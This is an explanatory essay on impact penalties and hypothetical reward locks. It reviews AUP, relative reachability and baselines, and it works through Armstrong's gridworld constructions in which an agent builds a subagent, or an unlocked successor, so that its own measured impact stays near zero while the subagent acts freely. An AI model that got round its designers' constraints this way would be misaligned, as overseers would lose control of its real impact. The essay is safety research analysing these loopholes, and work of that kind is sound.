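# Subagents, Impact Penalties and Reward Locks

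## The question and the terms it uses

An impact penalty lowers an artificial agent's reward according to how much the agent changes the world or its own abilities. A reward lock stops an agent from altering a particular part of its reward or goal. Designers could use either to constrain a capable agent, but either may stop working if the agent can build other agents.

Suppose a program runs a warehouse, and its reward rises with every order it ships and falls with every injury to a worker. The designers let the program rewrite most of its own software to become more efficient, but they lock the injury term. The program then writes a second controller, whose reward counts only shipped orders, and gives it control of the forklifts. The injury term in the first program is unchanged, but it is unclear whether the lock still protects anyone. It is also unclear whether a program with an injury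 term would have any reason to build a controller without one.

A version of this problem has already come up in research on impact penalties. Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher, showed in small gridworlds that an agent can keep its own measured impact low while a second agent that it built acts freely. How much of that result carries over to reward locks is an open question, and stating it precisely requires some terms from reinforcement learning.

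### Reward, policy and value

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns how to act from numerical rewards. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) uses the standard model, in which the agent observes the state of its environment at each time step, takes an action and receives a reward. The reward function is the rule that determines the reward, and the policy is the agent's rule for choosing actions in each state.

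Later rewards usually count for less. Each step of delay multiplies a reward by a discount factor, γ, between 0 and 1, so an agent with a low γ gives little weight to distant rewards. A value is the sum of the discounted rewards that an agent can expect. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) calls this sum a V-value when it is for a situation and a Q-value when it is for an action in that situation.

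Suppose a warehouse robot is three steps from the loading dock and will receive its only reward, 10, when it arrives. If γ is 0.9, a reward on the present step counts in full, and each step of delay multiplies its value by 0.9. If the robot steps towards the dock and keeps going, it arrives on the third step, so the Q-value of stepping towards the dock is 10 × 0.9² = 8.1. Waiting for one step and then walking gives 10 × 0.9³, or 7.29. Stepping backwards first delays arrival by two steps and gives about 6.56. The V-value of the robot's position is 8.1 if its policy is to walk straight to the dock, and 0 if its policy is to stand still for ever.

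The figure of 8.1 is also the robot's *attainable utility* for the goal of reaching the dock, which is the expected reward it could obtain if it pursued that goal as well as it can from now on. A robot on the same spot with no plan to visit the dock has the same attainable utility for that goal, because attainable utility measures what an agent is able to do, regardless of what it intends.

### Impact penalties

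Armstrong and Levinstein (2015), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, started from the worry that simple goals become dangerous when a very powerful AI pursues them. An AI with the goal of filtering spam could succeed by shutting down the internet. Listing everything such a system must not do is a long job, so they proposed to penalise impact in general, and wrote the AI's utility function as

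U = u − μR

In this formula, u scores the active goal, such as filtering spam. R is the penalty, not a reward, and grows with the AI's impact, while μ sets how heavily the penalty weighs against the goal. Armstrong and Levinstein wanted u to have an upper bound that the AI could easily approach, and R to have no upper bound, so that the AI would not accept a large penalty in exchange for a large gain on its goal. Choosing μ is harder. Designers could start with a μ so large that the AI does nothing and then lower it until the AI becomes useful, but they warned that the first reduction that gets the AI to act might already make it dangerous.

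The formula does not specify what R measures. One of their suggestions was to describe the world by millions or billions of different quantities, such as the air pressure in Dhaka and the closing numbers of the Shanghai stock exchange, and to penalise the AI for changing the probabilities of their values. Such a measure concerns the state of the world, regardless of who brought it about.

Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, chose to measure the agent's own abilities instead. Their method, attainable utility preservation (AUP), has the designer pick a set of auxiliary goals, each with its own reward function. The penalty for taking action a in state s is then

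Penalty(s, a) = Σᵢ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|

where ∅ is the action of doing nothing, and Qᵢ is the Q-value for auxiliary goal i on the assumption that the agent afterwards pursues goal i as well as it can. The auxiliary rewards may be on any scale, so the designer can divide the penalty by Σᵢ Qᵢ(s, ∅), the agent's total attainable utility if it does nothing now. The agent's final score is its ordinary reward minus λ times this ratio, with λ in the role of μ.

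In this example, the warehouse robot has one auxiliary goal, a reward of 10 for reaching a charging station two steps behind it. If the robot does nothing for one step and then turns back, it arrives on the third step, which is worth 8.1. If it steps towards the dock instead, the station is three steps away and the value drops to 7.29. The difference is 0.81, so the scaled penalty is 0.1. If the robot tips over a pallet that permanently blocks the way to the station, its attainable utility for the station falls to 0 and the scaled penalty is 1, ten times the penalty for a step. With γ at 0.996, the default in the experiments by Turner and colleagues, the penalty for a step is only 0.004, and the penalty for blocking the way is 250 times as large.

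Because the formula takes absolute differences, it penalises gains as well as losses. Stepping back towards the station would raise the attainable utility to 9 and incur a penalty of about 0.11, even though nobody minds a robot being able to reach its charger sooner. Turner and colleagues justified penalising gains with the example of shutdown. If the designers are about to switch the agent off, hiding from them raises its attainable utility for almost every goal compared with doing nothing, and a penalty on losses alone would let it hide without penalty.

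The auxiliary goals need not resemble what the designers want. Turner and colleagues drew theirs at random and found that as few as five could steer an agent away from side effects in small gridworlds. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) extends the method from Q-values to arbitrary scoring functions and adjusts λ while the system runs, with a guarantee on the long-run rate of undesirable outcomes.

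### Baselines

The *baseline* is the situation that an impact measure compares with the agent's actual situation. The starting state is an obvious choice, but the world changes even when the agent does nothing. In an example by Krakovna and colleagues, a sushi dish is on a conveyor belt moving towards a hungry customer. An agent penalised for irreversible departures from the starting state has an incentive to take the dish off the belt before the customer can eat it.

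The *inaction baseline* is the state the world would be in by now if the agent had never acted. The customer would still have eaten the sushi, so the agent can leave the dish alone. Armstrong and Levinstein used a variant in which the AI was never turned on. They imagined starting the AI with a signal through a noisy wire, with a tiny chance of failure, and compared the world where the signal arrives with the world where it doesn't.

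This baseline has its own fault, which Krakovna and colleagues call offsetting. Suppose the agent earns a reward for taking a vase off a belt that would carry it to destruction. In the baseline the vase breaks, so an agent that has saved it incurs a penalty for as long as the vase stays whole. The agent can end the penalty by putting the vase back on the belt after collecting its reward.

The *stepwise inaction baseline* is the state the world would be in if the agent had skipped only its latest action. This baseline penalizes each action once and doesn't penalize doing nothing. The AUP formula uses it, because Qᵢ(s, ∅) starts from the present state, however the agent got there. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (Turner, 2022) compares it with the alternatives in five gridworlds. The stepwise version of AUP passed all five tests, while the version with the inaction baseline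 put the vase back, and the version with the starting-state baseline stopped a moving pallet that it should have left alone.

Comparing single steps can miss slow effects. A vase that the agent has just put on the belt is still whole a moment later, and by the time it breaks, the baseline also includes the broken vase. The usual remedy is an *inaction rollout*, in which a model predicts what happens if the agent acts now and then does nothing for several steps. The penalty compares this with doing nothing throughout. The correction can be large. Turner and colleagues describe an agent that has two time steps to disable its off-switch and whose only auxiliary goal is to stay on. Under the single-step formula, the penalty for disabling the switch at once is 1, because an agent that waited could still disable it on the next step. Comparing with actual shutdown would give a penalty of 1/(1 −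 γ), which is 250 when γ is 0.996.

"Doing nothing" is not always a safe standard. In their review of the field, *Low-impact agency*, Naiff and Goel (2023) repeat the example of a self-driving car that is about to enter a bend and will crash if it does nothing.

### Subagents, successors and copies

A *subagent* is a system that an agent builds or programs and that acts alongside it. A *successor* is a system that an agent builds or turns into and that takes over its activity. A *copy* is a duplicate of an agent's mind, exact or with chosen changes. The terms overlap, since "copy" describes how a system was made and the other two describe what it does afterwards. If the warehouse program duplicates itself, deletes the injury term from the duplicate and gives it the forklifts, the duplicate is both a copy and a subagent. If the program then shuts down and leaves the duplicate to run the whole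 warehouse, the duplicate becomes its successor.

An agent that modifies itself also makes a successor by turning into one. In the formal models Everitt and colleagues set out in 2016, every action has one part that affects the world and another that selects the policy or utility function the agent will use at the next time step.

An agent might make other agents partly for safety. Self-Aware Systems' *rational agents have universal drives* (2013) points out that if a system spreads copies or proxies of itself over a wide area, losing any one of them matters less. The essay adds that each copy or proxy would still usually protect itself, because it can be surer of its own commitment to its goals than of anyone else's.

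### What a reward lock would protect

The reward lock is a hypothetical design for agents that can modify themselves, and the term is not established. The *locked component* is the part of the reward or goal that the lock protects. In the warehouse, this is the injury term. An *unlocked successor* is any successor, subagent or copy that lacks the locked component.

The 2016 paper by Everitt and colleagues includes a formal counterpart to a reward lock as a special case. If the agent can choose its next utility function only from a set with one member, it keeps its original utility function whatever it does. This locks the whole goal, whereas a reward lock might cover only one term. Everitt and colleagues put little trust in barriers, since a highly intelligent agent would probably find ways to modify itself anyway. They favour agents that choose to keep their goals because a changed agent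 would serve those goals less well.

A lock could protect any of three things, and they come apart easily.

The *reward signal* is the number the agent receives at each step. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) lists the places where an agent might interfere with its reward: the machine register that holds the signal, the code that computes it, the observations that go into the computation, and the feedback that trains the code. A lock on the register would keep the warehouse program from writing in a higher number. But the program could still disable the system that reports injuries, and the register would then hold, unaltered, a number that is too high.

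Another is the *stored reward function*, the code that computes the number. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, call it the implemented reward function and distinguish it from the intended reward function, which would encourage the task the designers have in mind. Their example is a gridworld of rocks and diamonds, where two parameters set the reward for bringing each kind of object to a goal area. The designers want only diamonds. The agent can flip the parameters between −1 and +1 by standing on certain tiles, and the best plan for an ordinary reinforcement learner is to set both to +1 and collect everything. A lock on the parameters would prevent this. But the gridworld starts with parameters that reward rocks by mistake and relies on a user to correct them, so a lock that also kept the user out would make the mistake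 permanent.

The third is the *goal the agent actually pursues*, meaning whatever its planning steers towards. *actual effectiveness*, a short article on AI design, considers a self-modifying AI that may not alter the representation of its utility function. That code can stay unchanged but stop guiding behaviour if the AI changes the probabilities that it multiplies by the utilities, or any other part that affects its actions. Training can also make the goal an agent pursues differ from its reward function, even without self-modification. Turner describes a possible future in which agents are rewarded for completing tasks but learn to pursue other objectives, such as staying alive and gaining resources, that coincided with reward during training. Locking such an agent's reward function would preserve something the agent was not pursuing.

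Armstrong and Levinstein had a related worry about impact penalties. The AI calculates R from its own probability estimates, and they asked what would happen if it modified the part of itself that produces those estimates. They were not fully reassured by the argument that an AI committed to low impact will make sure its future versions are too.

### The likeness between the two constraints

AUP adds up changes in what one particular agent could attain. Naiff and Goel call this kind of measure "indexical", Armstrong's term for agent-relative. A reward lock likewise holds in place a component of one particular agent's reward. In both cases the constrained agent can make other agents, and the constraint does not automatically extend to them. In the 2016 model of self-modification, for example, locking the agent to a single utility function does not restrict the part of each action that affects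 the world, so it does not stop the agent from building another machine.

The comparison is an inference from this likeness, since work on impact penalties contains little about locks. The two constraints also differ in a way that could matter a good deal. A penalty reduces the agent's reward for certain actions, which gives it a motive to look for a less penalized way of getting the same result, whereas a lock prevents the agent from editing the component but leaves the agent's motives unchanged.

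## How a subagent keeps its maker's measured impact low

Armstrong's case against AUP rests on two gridworlds, small maps of squares on which a simulated robot takes one action per turn. In both, the designers use a penalty to try to keep the robot away from something, but the robot gets around the penalty by building a second robot.

### The teleporter world

The simpler map comes from *Appendix*, a short 2020 post. A robot earns a reward of 1 for pressing a blue button, which it can reach by walking down a very long corridor. On each turn it can move to any of the eight squares around it, handle anything in those squares, or do nothing. Every three squares along the top of the corridor there is an alcove containing a glowing square. The alcoves alternate between one and two squares deep. A robot that reaches a glowing square can teleport anywhere from then on, which represents becoming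 very powerful.

The designers try to prevent this with an AUP penalty that has a single auxiliary goal, a reward of Ω for standing on a red button. No path leads to the button, so only a robot that can teleport can reach it. The robot's attainable utility for this goal therefore depends on its distance from the nearest glowing square. If that square is k turns away, teleporting takes one more turn, so the attainable utility is Ωγᵏ⁺¹.

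Armstrong leaves Ω and γ as symbols, but suppose Ω is 100 and γ is 0.9. The robot starts two moves from a glowing square, so its attainable utility is 100 × 0.9³ = 72.9. A step closer would raise this to 81, and a step away would lower it to 65.6. Compared with doing nothing, the unscaled penalties for those steps are 8.1 and 7.3. The blue button is worth only 1, so the robot takes neither step.

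The robot can still reach the button, because the alcoves are spaced so that it can zigzag there while always staying exactly two moves from the nearest glowing square. Its attainable utility therefore never changes along the way. (If the only glowing squares were at the two ends of the corridor, a large enough Ω would keep the robot from moving towards the button at all.) The penalty does what the designers wanted, since the robot completes its task, a little slowly, and never learns to teleport.

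Now suppose the parts for a second robot lie within reach. The robot assembles them in a neighbouring square and stays where it is. Throughout the assembly, its best way to reach the red button is still to walk two squares and teleport, so its attainable utility stays at 72.9 and no step incurs a penalty. Once the subagent is ready, its maker does nothing from then on. The subagent walks two squares to the nearest alcove, gains the power to teleport, and lands on the blue button on the third turn.

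The maker receives the reward because any robot on the blue button counts. Armstrong adds that if the rules required the maker itself to be there, the subagent could disable the maker and carry it to the button. Building a subagent is faster than walking whenever the walk would take over three turns longer than the assembly. If the walk takes 40 turns and the assembly takes 10, building a subagent brings the reward on turn 13 instead of turn 40, which makes it worth 0.25 instead of 0.015.

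The maker's inactivity matters as much as the careful assembly. When the maker's latest action is to do nothing, the present state is the same as the stepwise inaction baseline, so the penalty is zero whatever the subagent is doing. In *stepwise inaction and non indexical impact measures* (2020), Armstrong points out that this is true of every impact measure that uses the stepwise baseline, because the distance between a state and itself is always zero. This holds only in a world without chance events, since otherwise the measure also picks up random variation.

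If the maker couldn't stand still forever, it could step back and forth between squares at the same distance from an alcove. A powerful subagent could also hold its maker's attainable utility steady in other ways. If the penalty covered only gains, the subagent could dismantle its maker. If the penalty also covered losses, the subagent could first commit to teleporting to the red button within two turns if the maker ever asked. The maker would never ask, but its ability to ask would keep its attainable utility up.

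The example shows a limit of the reasoning behind AUP. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, which builds on AUP, justifies the method on the grounds that an action with large effects on many auxiliary goals probably also has a large effect on the true objective. That may well be correct, but an action with small effects on the auxiliary goals could still have a large effect on the true objective. Assembling the subagent puts a teleporting robot into the world without changing its maker's attainable utility at all.

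### The button world under the stepwise baseline

Armstrong developed the idea at greater length in *Subagents and impact measures, full and fully illustrated* (2020). The robot in this second map moves only horizontally and vertically, one square per turn. It can handle objects in the eight squares around it, and three pieces to its west fit together into a subagent with the same abilities. The robot can also speak. The maker earns a reward of 1 the first time any robot steps on a blue button in the east.

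A red button again defines the auxiliary goal, which gives a reward of 1 the first time any robot steps on the button. This map has no teleporter and nothing dangerous near the red button. The button stands for whatever ability the designers want to limit. Armstrong suggests that readers who need a reason to limit it can imagine that a robot lingering near the button has a small chance of escaping into the real world. The robot's total score is its reward for the blue button minus ω times the penalty, where ω has the same role as λ in AUP.

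A robot d squares from the red button has an attainable utility of γᵈ for pressing it. The maker starts eight squares away, so if γ is 0.9, its attainable utility is 0.9⁸, or 0.43. The direct route to the blue button takes nine turns and passes the red button in a short corridor. When the maker is one square from the red button, its attainable utility has risen to 0.9. Under the stepwise baseline, it incurs a penalty for the increase at each step, which totals 0.47 if ω is 1. Pressing the blue button on the ninth turn is worth only 0.9⁹, or 0.39, so the maker would lose more than it gained by taking this route, even before the penalties for moving away from the red button again.

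The maker can avoid this by building a subagent, provided that no step of the construction changes its own attainable utility. A half-built subagent could change that utility if it offered a faster way to the red button than walking. Armstrong checks a case where the button is very close, diagonally south-west of the maker, and the maker is building the subagent directly to the south. Finishing the subagent would take at least one turn, and the subagent would need another to step onto the button. The maker could walk there in two turns, which is at least as fast, so the half-built subagent doesn't increase the maker's attainable utility. The one exception is a subagent that the maker builds on the button itself.

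Activating the subagent takes more care. Suppose the maker builds it one square nearer to the red button than itself, and the subagent immediately heads for the button. The auxiliary reward is given whichever robot presses the button, so the maker could obtain it in seven turns by standing still. The maker's attainable utility would rise from 0.43 to 0.48, and it would incur a penalty for the difference.

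Armstrong's remedy is to program the subagent to do nothing on its first two turns and then do whatever its maker wants. The maker writes this program while the subagent still has no legs, then attaches the legs and switches it on. Waiting two turns cancels any head start, because a subagent in one of the eight surrounding squares is at most two moves nearer to the button than its maker. The maker's best plan for the red button is still to walk there, so its attainable utility is still 0.43 and activation incurs no penalty. From then on the maker does nothing, and two turns later the subagent is free of any constraint.

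A fixed delay doesn't work if the maker needs longer than that to reach the red button. If the button is eight squares away, the maker would still be walking when the two turns ran out. A subagent that then blocked the maker's path would lower the maker's attainable utility, and the calculation at the moment of activation would include that loss. Armstrong's more general version therefore makes the subagent's behaviour depend on what the maker does. If the maker heads for the red button, the subagent helps or hinders it just enough to keep the maker's attainable utility at the old value. Once it is clear that the maker is not heading there, the subagent can act without this restriction.

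The maker never heads for the red button. Attainable utility is defined by what would happen if it did, so the subagent has to behave well only in a situation that both robots know will not arise.

### Policy rollouts

A natural objection is that the penalty measures impact only one turn ahead. Inaction rollouts are meant to catch delayed effects, which include a subagent that waits for two turns.

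Armstrong considers a more general version, in which the prediction assumes the maker follows a fixed policy, π₀, for a number of turns. The penalty takes the state after the maker's action and the state after doing nothing, runs both forward under π₀, and compares the maker's attainable utility at the end. The subagent is now programmed to preserve the maker's ability to press the red button as long as the maker follows π₀, but can do anything else. If the maker ever departs from π₀, this restriction ends immediately.

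Both predictions assume that the maker follows π₀, and in both the subagent leaves the maker's abilities intact, so building the subagent incurs no penalty. The maker actually does nothing, so it departs from π₀ as soon as π₀ prescribes anything else. From then on, the subagent is unrestricted.

A reader called Gurkenglas pointed out a mistake in the first version of this argument, in which the maker released its subagent by spinning. If the maker only waits, nothing happens, but if it spins and then waits, the subagent moves all over the map. A rollout would show this difference, so the maker would incur a penalty for the spin. In Armstrong's corrected version, the maker gives no special signal, since doing nothing is enough to depart from π₀ and never incurs a stepwise penalty.

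The correction does not help if π₀ is the policy of doing nothing, as in an ordinary inaction rollout. The maker then does the same thing in reality as in the prediction, so the subagent cannot tell the two apart and has to behave in reality as it would in the prediction. The same is true if the rollout uses the maker's actual policy. Armstrong accepts that the subagent is never completely free in these cases, and recommends using the same policy for the baseline and the rollout.

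Another reader argued, in the comments on *stepwise inaction and non indexical impact measures*, that inaction rollouts leave only a small problem. If an auxiliary reward counts no matter which robot obtains it, and the subagent eventually obtains it, the rollout will include that event and the maker will incur a penalty for building the subagent. Designers could then choose auxiliary goals that any active subagent would achieve. The reader suggested a reward for reaching any state other than the one before the subagent existed. A working subagent would soon leave that state, whereas a maker that did nothing would stay in it.

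Armstrong doubted that designers could set up such a goal without first working out how to recognise subagents. The reader answered that they would need to recognise only the starting state. Armstrong's stronger reply was that the penalty for creating a subagent must be larger than the penalty for other useful actions, so showing that some penalty applies is not enough. For the agent to do anything, designers must set the penalty's weight low enough to make some useful action worthwhile. Creating an intelligent subagent, which would have fine control over the auxiliary rewards, might well be the useful action with the smallest penalty.

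The two did agree that an inaction rollout in effect replaces the stepwise baseline with an inaction baseline that begins when the subagent does. This can give the maker another reason to build a subagent. A driver on a winding road has to keep turning the wheel, and a stepwise penalty with inaction rollouts counts each turn as a large effect, because the car would crash without it. An inaction baseline does not penalise such actions repeatedly, and the maker can switch to one by building a subagent.

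Rollouts are also finite. The planning agents that Turner and colleagues tested predicted events only up to the ninth time step. A two-turn wait is enough to get around a single-step penalty, and by the same reasoning, a longer wait should be enough to get around a penalty that uses a fixed-length rollout.

### The short corridor under the inaction baseline

In the button world nothing happens unless a robot acts, so the inaction baseline is always the starting state, where the maker's attainable utility is 0.9⁸. If the subagent changes what its maker could attain, the maker incurs a penalty on every turn that the change lasts, and can no longer avoid it just by doing nothing.

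To keep the example simple, Armstrong starts with a penalty on gains alone:

D = max(0, γᵈ − γ⁸)

where d is the maker's present distance from the red button. The penalty is zero as long as the maker stays at least eight squares away. If ω is high, this closes the short corridor to the maker and leaves only a long, winding one, which takes 28 turns. The reward at the end of it is worth 0.9²⁸, or 0.05.

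A subagent can go down the short corridor in nine turns, so using one is faster than the long walk if building it takes fewer than 19 turns. If building it takes five turns, the reward arrives on turn 14 and is worth 0.23, over four times as much as with the long walk.

On its way, the subagent passes directly above the red button. At that point it could press the button in a single move, so its own attainable utility for the auxiliary goal is 0.9. But the formula contains only the maker's attainable utility. The maker is still at its starting point, eight squares away, and its figure is still 0.43. The penalty is zero, though it would be 0.47 if the maker stood on the same square. (This requires that the maker cannot command the subagent. If it could call out "go south" and the subagent obeyed, the maker too could have the button pressed in one turn.)

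In some layouts, sending a subagent is better than anything the maker could do alone. A one-way door just west of the blue button normally prevents robots from going back towards the red button. Without the door, a robot in the last stretch of the long corridor could double back, so that stretch is less than eight squares from the red button. The maker would then incur penalties on either route, starting at 0.05 per turn at seven squares and rising as it gets closer. It incurs none if it stays at home and sends a subagent.

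#### From ability to outcome

This baseline still restricts the subagent somewhat. Armstrong moves the red button into the middle of the short corridor, so that any robot using the corridor has to step on it. If the maker builds a subagent that will go straight through, the maker's best plan for the auxiliary goal is to wait for the subagent to press the button. The maker's attainable utility rises to 0.9⁷ when the subagent sets out and reaches 1 when it arrives. The penalty per turn grows from 0.05 to 0.57, so if ω is high, the short route is a bad plan and the subagent has to take the long way round.

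Changing the rules again shows how weak the remaining restriction is. Suppose the auxiliary reward comes only if a robot stays on the red button for an odd number of turns. The maker can program its subagent to stay on the button for two turns and then walk on, so the auxiliary reward never comes and the maker incurs no penalty. The maker cannot avoid the penalty this way itself, because its attainable utility is what it would get if it tried to obtain the auxiliary reward, and a robot that was trying would not stay for the second turn. The maker's attainable utility therefore rises as it approaches the button, whatever it intends to do there.

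The maker must therefore follow the rule "do not become able to press the button", while the subagent must follow the rule "do not press the button". Armstrong compares the change to moving from AUP to "twenty billion questions", Armstrong and Levinstein's measure based on a long list of facts about the world.

Whether the weaker rule is good enough depends on why the designers chose the auxiliary goal. In the teleporter world, they wanted to prevent teleporting. They chose the red button because only a robot that could teleport could reach it, and they didn't mind a robot standing on it. Armstrong applies the result to that map in the discussion of *stepwise inaction and non indexical impact measures*. The maker may neither press the button nor gain the power to teleport. The subagent may not press the button either, but it may gain the power to teleport, which is what the designers wanted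 to prevent.

#### Why the program has to be fixed early

The maker builds the subagent in much the same order as before, with the program first and the legs last. The program again has two parts. The first keeps the subagent inactive until it observes that its maker is not pursuing the red button, and the second then lets it act freely within certain restrictions, such as never pressing the button itself. Because of the first part, the subagent would not affect a maker that pursued the button, so the maker's attainable utility does not change.

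Armstrong advises writing the subagent's program as early as possible and making it hard to change. If the maker can still reprogram a nearly finished subagent, the subagent is a tool that may add to what the maker could attain. Suppose the subagent will be twice as fast as its maker and stands seven squares from the red button, which it could reach in four turns. If the maker could reprogram and finish it in two turns, it could get the button pressed in six. The maker's attainable utility would then be 0.9⁶, or 0.53, instead of 0.43, and it would incur a penalty of 0.10 per turn for as long as it had that option. If the program were hardwired, the subagent would add nothing to the maker's attainable utility, because the maker could not send it to the button.

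The examples under this baseline use a penalty that counts only gains in attainable utility. A subagent is much less useful for avoiding a penalty on losses, and the full AUP penalty counts both gains and losses.

### What the examples assume

Armstrong worked out what an optimal agent would do in the two constructed gridworlds, but did not train an agent to see whether it would build a subagent. The agents that Turner and colleagues trained could not have built one, because they could only move in four directions or do nothing. Good results in those tests are therefore compatible with Armstrong's argument, but neither the results nor the argument shows how a trained agent with more options would behave.

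The construction requires the maker to have a rich set of actions. A commenter on *Appendix* accepted the example but wanted it stated openly that the maker can make requests of its subagent and give it any policy, including one that depends on past events as well as the present state. Armstrong replied that the ability to manipulate anything in the neighbouring squares included all of this, but agreed that it was worth pointing out. The argument does not apply in a map where a robot's arms can only push crates.

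The subagent also has to be predictable. The maker's attainable utility depends on how the subagent would respond if the maker pursued the auxiliary goal, so the maker needs to know that response in advance, and the subagent needs to recognise what its maker is doing. A commenter on *Subagents and impact measures, full and fully illustrated* thought this was circular, because what the subagent does depends on which of the maker's actions are best for the auxiliary goal, and which actions are best depends on what the subagent does. Armstrong answered that the maker knows the subagent's program because it wrote it, and that the subagent could run the same calculation or even read the maker's mind. The commenter objected that mind-reading breaks the usual formal separation between an agent and its environment. In the button world, the subagent can avoid the calculation by getting out of the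 way whenever its maker starts moving. It is less clear that such a simple rule exists in a complicated environment.

The maker has to build the subagent from materials that are easy to get and that it can spare. In the button world, three suitable pieces lie next to the maker, and using them uses up nothing it needs to reach the red button. Armstrong notes that building a subagent would usually consume resources and so lower the maker's attainable utility, a loss the subagent would have to make up for. A badly placed subagent could also block its maker's path.

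Naiff and Goel, who reviewed the argument in 2023, concluded that the conditions on a subagent are loose and would not stop an agent from gaining power. Armstrong is also fairly confident of this, but he gives reasons, not a proof, that an agent could always build a suitable subagent. With many auxiliary goals, the subagent has to keep its maker's attainable utility steady for all of them at once, which is much harder than keeping it steady for one red button. But a real environment offers many more actions than a gridworld, and the subagent may be intelligent enough to satisfy many constraints together. The subagent also need not reduce the penalty to zero. Almost anything useful an agent does will incur some penalty, so a subagent is worth building if it brings the total below what the agent would incur by working alone.

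Flo, who summarised *Appendix* for the Alignment Newsletter, was not sure this would be so easy. An agent that can build subagents might get most of its attainable utility from that ability, because it could build a specialised machine to pursue any auxiliary goal. If specialised machines are easier to build than a general one, and the agent can't build many, then spending its effort on one powerful general subagent would reduce its attainable utility for all the auxiliary goals. The penalty could be high enough to rule the subagent out.

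## Why penalties on one agent's abilities miss its subagents

How easily an agent could build a useful subagent depends on its environment. The subagent is useful because of a weakness in the penalty's definition, which Armstrong worked out in general, without relying on any gridworld.

### Measures of an agent and measures of the world

A measure is *agent-relative* if its value in a given state depends on which agent it is about. Attainable utility is a clear case. Write vᵢ(s, π) for the expected reward for goal i if the agent follows policy π from state s. The agent's attainable utility is then

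Vᵢ(s) = max over π of vᵢ(s, π)

where the maximum covers the policies of one particular agent. The subagent in the button world could pass right beside the red button without penalty because the maximum covered only its maker's policies.

*Relative reachability*, the measure that Krakovna and colleagues proposed, is also agent-relative. It penalises an agent for losing the ability to bring about states of the world. The reachability of state y from state x is

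R(x; y) = max over π of E[γᴺ]

where N is the number of steps the agent takes to get from x to y under policy π, and E is the expected value. If γ is 0.9, a state ten steps away has a reachability of 0.35. A state that the agent can never bring about, such as one where a smashed vase is whole again, has a reachability of 0.

The "twenty billion questions" measure contains no maximum over anyone's policies. Armstrong and Levinstein describe each possible world by the values of their chosen variables, and write X for the event that the AI is switched on. One version of their penalty is

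R = max over w of |P(w | X) − P(w | not X)|

where w is a combination of values and R is now the penalty, not reachability. If some combination has a probability of 0.10 without the AI and 0.13 with it, the penalty is at least 0.03. It makes no difference whether the AI caused the change directly or built a machine that caused it.

A baseline can also be relative to an agent. The stepwise inaction baseline replaces one agent's latest action with doing nothing, so a maker that did nothing incurred no penalty in the gridworlds. Armstrong's general result therefore uses the inaction baseline, which does not depend on what the agent has done.

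### Excess power

Relative reachability and AUP are both instances of one formula. If s is the actual state and s′ is the baseline state, the penalty is

D = Σᵢ wᵢ f(Vᵢ(s) − Vᵢ(s′))

Each wᵢ is a positive weight, and the function f turns a change in attainable utility into a penalty. AUP uses f(x) = |x| and auxiliary goals that the designer picks. Relative reachability has one goal for each state, which is to reach that state. It uses f(x) = max(0, −x), so it counts only losses. Naiff and Goel call penalties of this form "value difference" measures.

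Now suppose the agent has built a subagent. Armstrong describes the subagent's program by a function σ, so that when the agent follows policy π, the subagent follows σ(π). This function can represent any degree of obedience, from a subagent that ignores the agent, with the same σ(π) for every π, to one whose policy changes with the agent's orders.

The maker's *excess power* for goal i is the most it could attain, given how the subagent would respond, minus the baseline value:

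P(maker) = max over π of vᵢ(s, [π, σ(π)]) − Vᵢ(s′)

The excess power of the pair is the most they could attain if both of them pursued goal i:

P(pair) = max over π and ρ of vᵢ(s, [π, ρ]) − Vᵢ(s′)

where ρ is any policy open to the subagent. The penalty limits P(maker), but the designers would like to limit P(pair).

The pair's excess power is at least as large as the maker's (P(pair) ≥ P(maker)). This is because every combination [π, σ(π)] is also one of the combinations [π, ρ], and adding combinations to a set cannot lower its maximum.

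If f counts only losses, having more power never raises the penalty, so f(P(pair)) ≤ f(P(maker)) for every goal. Multiplying by the weights and summing over the goals gives D(pair) ≤ D(maker). If the designers keep the maker's penalty low, they also keep the pair's penalty low, even if they don't know that a subagent exists.

If f counts only gains, the inequality reverses to D(pair) ≥ D(maker). A low penalty for the maker then doesn't limit how high the penalty would be if the formula included the pair.

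For example, suppose the baseline value is 0.5 for a single goal with a weight of 1. The maker could attain 0.5 alone and 0.9 together with the subagent. The measured penalty on gains is 0, but for the pair it would be 0.4. If the maker could instead attain only 0.2 alone, the measured penalty on losses would be 0.3. The pair's penalty on losses would be the same if the subagent could add nothing, and smaller if it could add something.

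A penalty on gains still has some effect. Whatever policy the maker follows, the resulting reward for goal i can't exceed the reward from its best policy for that goal. If the maker and subagent will obtain 0.7, the maker could attain at least 0.7, so its penalty on gains is at least 0.2. The penalty therefore limits how much auxiliary reward the two will actually obtain, but not how much they could obtain if they both tried. This is why, in the button world, the subagent only had to avoid pressing the red button, while the maker had to avoid even becoming able to press it.

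#### Why the formula leaves the subagent out

The obvious fix is to put P(pair) into the penalty. To calculate it, designers would have to identify the subagent and list the policies it could follow. *Subagents and impact measures, full and fully illustrated* shows the difficulty by replacing the subagent with a boulder, which the maker sends rolling down the short corridor, past the red button and onto the blue one. It makes little sense to ask what would happen if the boulder decided to turn south. But a subagent with a fixed program is just as unable to turn south, since its program determines its path as momentum determines the boulder's. Armstrong says in the discussion of *stepwise inaction and non indexical impact measures* that he feels identifying subagents in general is unsolvable.

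The presence of people makes the loophole even harder to fix. A commenter on the illustrated post blamed the loophole on the penalty's failure to distinguish subagents from people. They considered removing the comparison with doing nothing, but thought the agent would then have an incentive to stop anyone nearby from becoming too good at an auxiliary goal. They concluded that a robust measure would have to include details of the environment, much as people consider a child's age when deciding who is responsible for a vase the child broke. Another commenter disagreed and thought responsibility was the wrong concept to use in measuring impact.

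### What an absolute penalty still restricts

AUP counts gains and losses together, and |x| is the sum of max(0, x) and max(0, −x), so both results apply to it. A low AUP penalty means the pair has not become much less able to achieve the auxiliary goals and will not actually achieve them much better than the baseline. The pair can still become far more able to achieve them.

Armstrong compares this to trying to keep a fixed amount of cash in one's pocket. A person could spend or drop any extra cash but carry a bank card, and so could always get more.

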